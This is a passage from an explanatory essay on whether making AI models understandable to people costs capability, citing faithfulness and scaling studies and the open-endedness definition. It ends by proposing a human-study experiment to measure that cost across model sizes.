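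It may already have done so. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, all since superseded, with the same five language models as readers. A reader sees a model's verdict on one case, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and predicts its verdict on a similar case, with and without the model's explanation. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

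If explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Scores rose steadily with model size in the open Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. The smallest Qwen model misled all five readers 15.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so 5.8% of the time, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro 7.8%. Larger image classifiers don't reliably give better explanations either, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

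Language models can also put people's skills into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models described what expert tutors were doing in recorded conversations, and novices learned more from these descriptions than from a framework based on interviews with experts. But these were human skills, so the result is weak evidence about strategies that no person has used.

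None of these experiments measured how much capability a model loses by being understandable. Madsen and colleagues' comparison of language models with and without a concept module comes closer. The small, fixed offset they report is in the exponents that describe how fast loss falls as computing power grows. For models that write one token after another, the exponent is −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. A fixed difference in exponents is not a fixed cost. When computing power grows a thousandfold, as it did across their models, the readable model's loss relative to the ordinary model's shrinks by a factor of

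1000^0.010 ≈ 1.07.

If the exponents are taken literally, the cost falls with scale and eventually turns negative. Madsen and colleagues think the second exponent is probably too steep, because the concept list is the same size in every model, which handicaps the smallest models most. Their results therefore show no sign of a growing cost but can't establish that it is constant.

Their four computed measures of readability, including the share of each prediction that passes through concepts, also improved with computing power. However, people did not take the same test at each model size, and only the last step of these models is readable. Gao and colleagues' sparse models meet a stricter standard, and they became harder to keep readable as they grew.

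### Systems meant to keep inventing

For a system meant to keep making discoveries, understandability can be part of the goal. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system *open-ended* for an observer if its products are both novel and learnable to that observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after studying the first t products, and let E be the expected value.

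- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something more surprising is always still to come.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the earlier products always helps.

Suppose a student reads a laboratory's papers in order and tries to predict later ones (the figures are invented). After reading 5 papers, her prediction error is 40% for paper 10 and 60% for paper 20, so the work is getting more surprising. After she reads 15, her error for paper 20 falls to 30%, so she is learning. If it stayed at 60% however much she read, the papers would be novel but the laboratory would not be open-ended for her.

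Some observers can learn from a system that others can't. Hughes and colleagues expect that an average Go player will at some point stop learning from AlphaZero's play because its style is too unusual to copy. They argue that people can't guide a system whose products they don't understand, so a system becomes both less safe and less useful when its observers can no longer understand what it produces.

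Excluding unreadable discoveries by definition doesn't show that they are worthless. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that AlphaFold predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level, although its predictions have not yet given people new intuitions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish that the hypothesis is true even if nobody read it. Learnability is also a fairly weak requirement, since a player may get better at guessing an engine's moves without knowing the reasons for them.

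Still, under this definition, people who put off understanding a few discoveries may find it hard to catch up when each discovery builds on the last. If the student stops at paper 5, paper 20 remains as baffling as it was, and later papers are even harder to understand.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Mayne and colleagues kept the readers the same while they changed the model, but their readers were programs. Madsen and colleagues changed the size of the model but had no readers. A decisive experiment would need several model sizes, one fixed test on people and a full trade-off curve at each size. It could work like this:

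1. Train one family of models at five sizes, each with ten times the computing power of the one before. At each size, train an unconstrained baseline and five versions that enforce the requirement more and more strictly.
2. Show the constrained versions' solutions to people from one pool, assigned at random, with the same time limit. Half of the solutions are wrong, and some of those come from a model trained to mislead. Each person sees solutions from only one size of model, so that practice on one size can't help with another.
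3. At each size, find the most accurate version whose errors people catch at least 80% of the time. The cost is the baseline's accuracy minus that version's.

With 1,000 wrong solutions for each of the 25 constrained versions, the catch rate would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Adding an equal number of right solutions would bring the total to 50,000 judgements, about three times as many as Kirchner and colleagues collected. The study would need more than that, because judgements by the same person are not independent.

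The problems must be difficult even for the largest model. Otherwise every version would score near 100% and the cost would seem to vanish. The problems also need known answers, and few problems that hard have them.

Researchers should choose how to measure the cost in advance, because the choice can determine whether the cost appears to grow. Suppose the baseline's error rate falls from 20% to 10% to 2% as the models grow, and the readable version's falls from 24% to 13% to 4%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3 to 2, but the ratio of the readable version's error rate to the baseline's rises from 1.2 to 1.3 to 2.

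A solution can also help a reader just by giving away the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* addresses this by showing a weaker model more and more of a reasoning trace and recording its accuracy at each point. The same procedure with human readers would show whether they benefit from the steps themselves. One of the constrained systems should be a solver with a separate translator, like Kim and Lee's. Its accuracy hardly falls, so any growing cost would appear as correct answers that readers can't verify.

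To find out how far learning can raise people's limit, some readers should first study solutions from the model they will judge, while others study unrelated ones. The second group would be the control that the grandmaster study lacked.

Even if the cost were the same at all five sizes, it could still rise at larger ones. In the invented game, the cost is exactly zero until the system can handle more than 20 rules, and no one could predict the rise from the scores up to that point.
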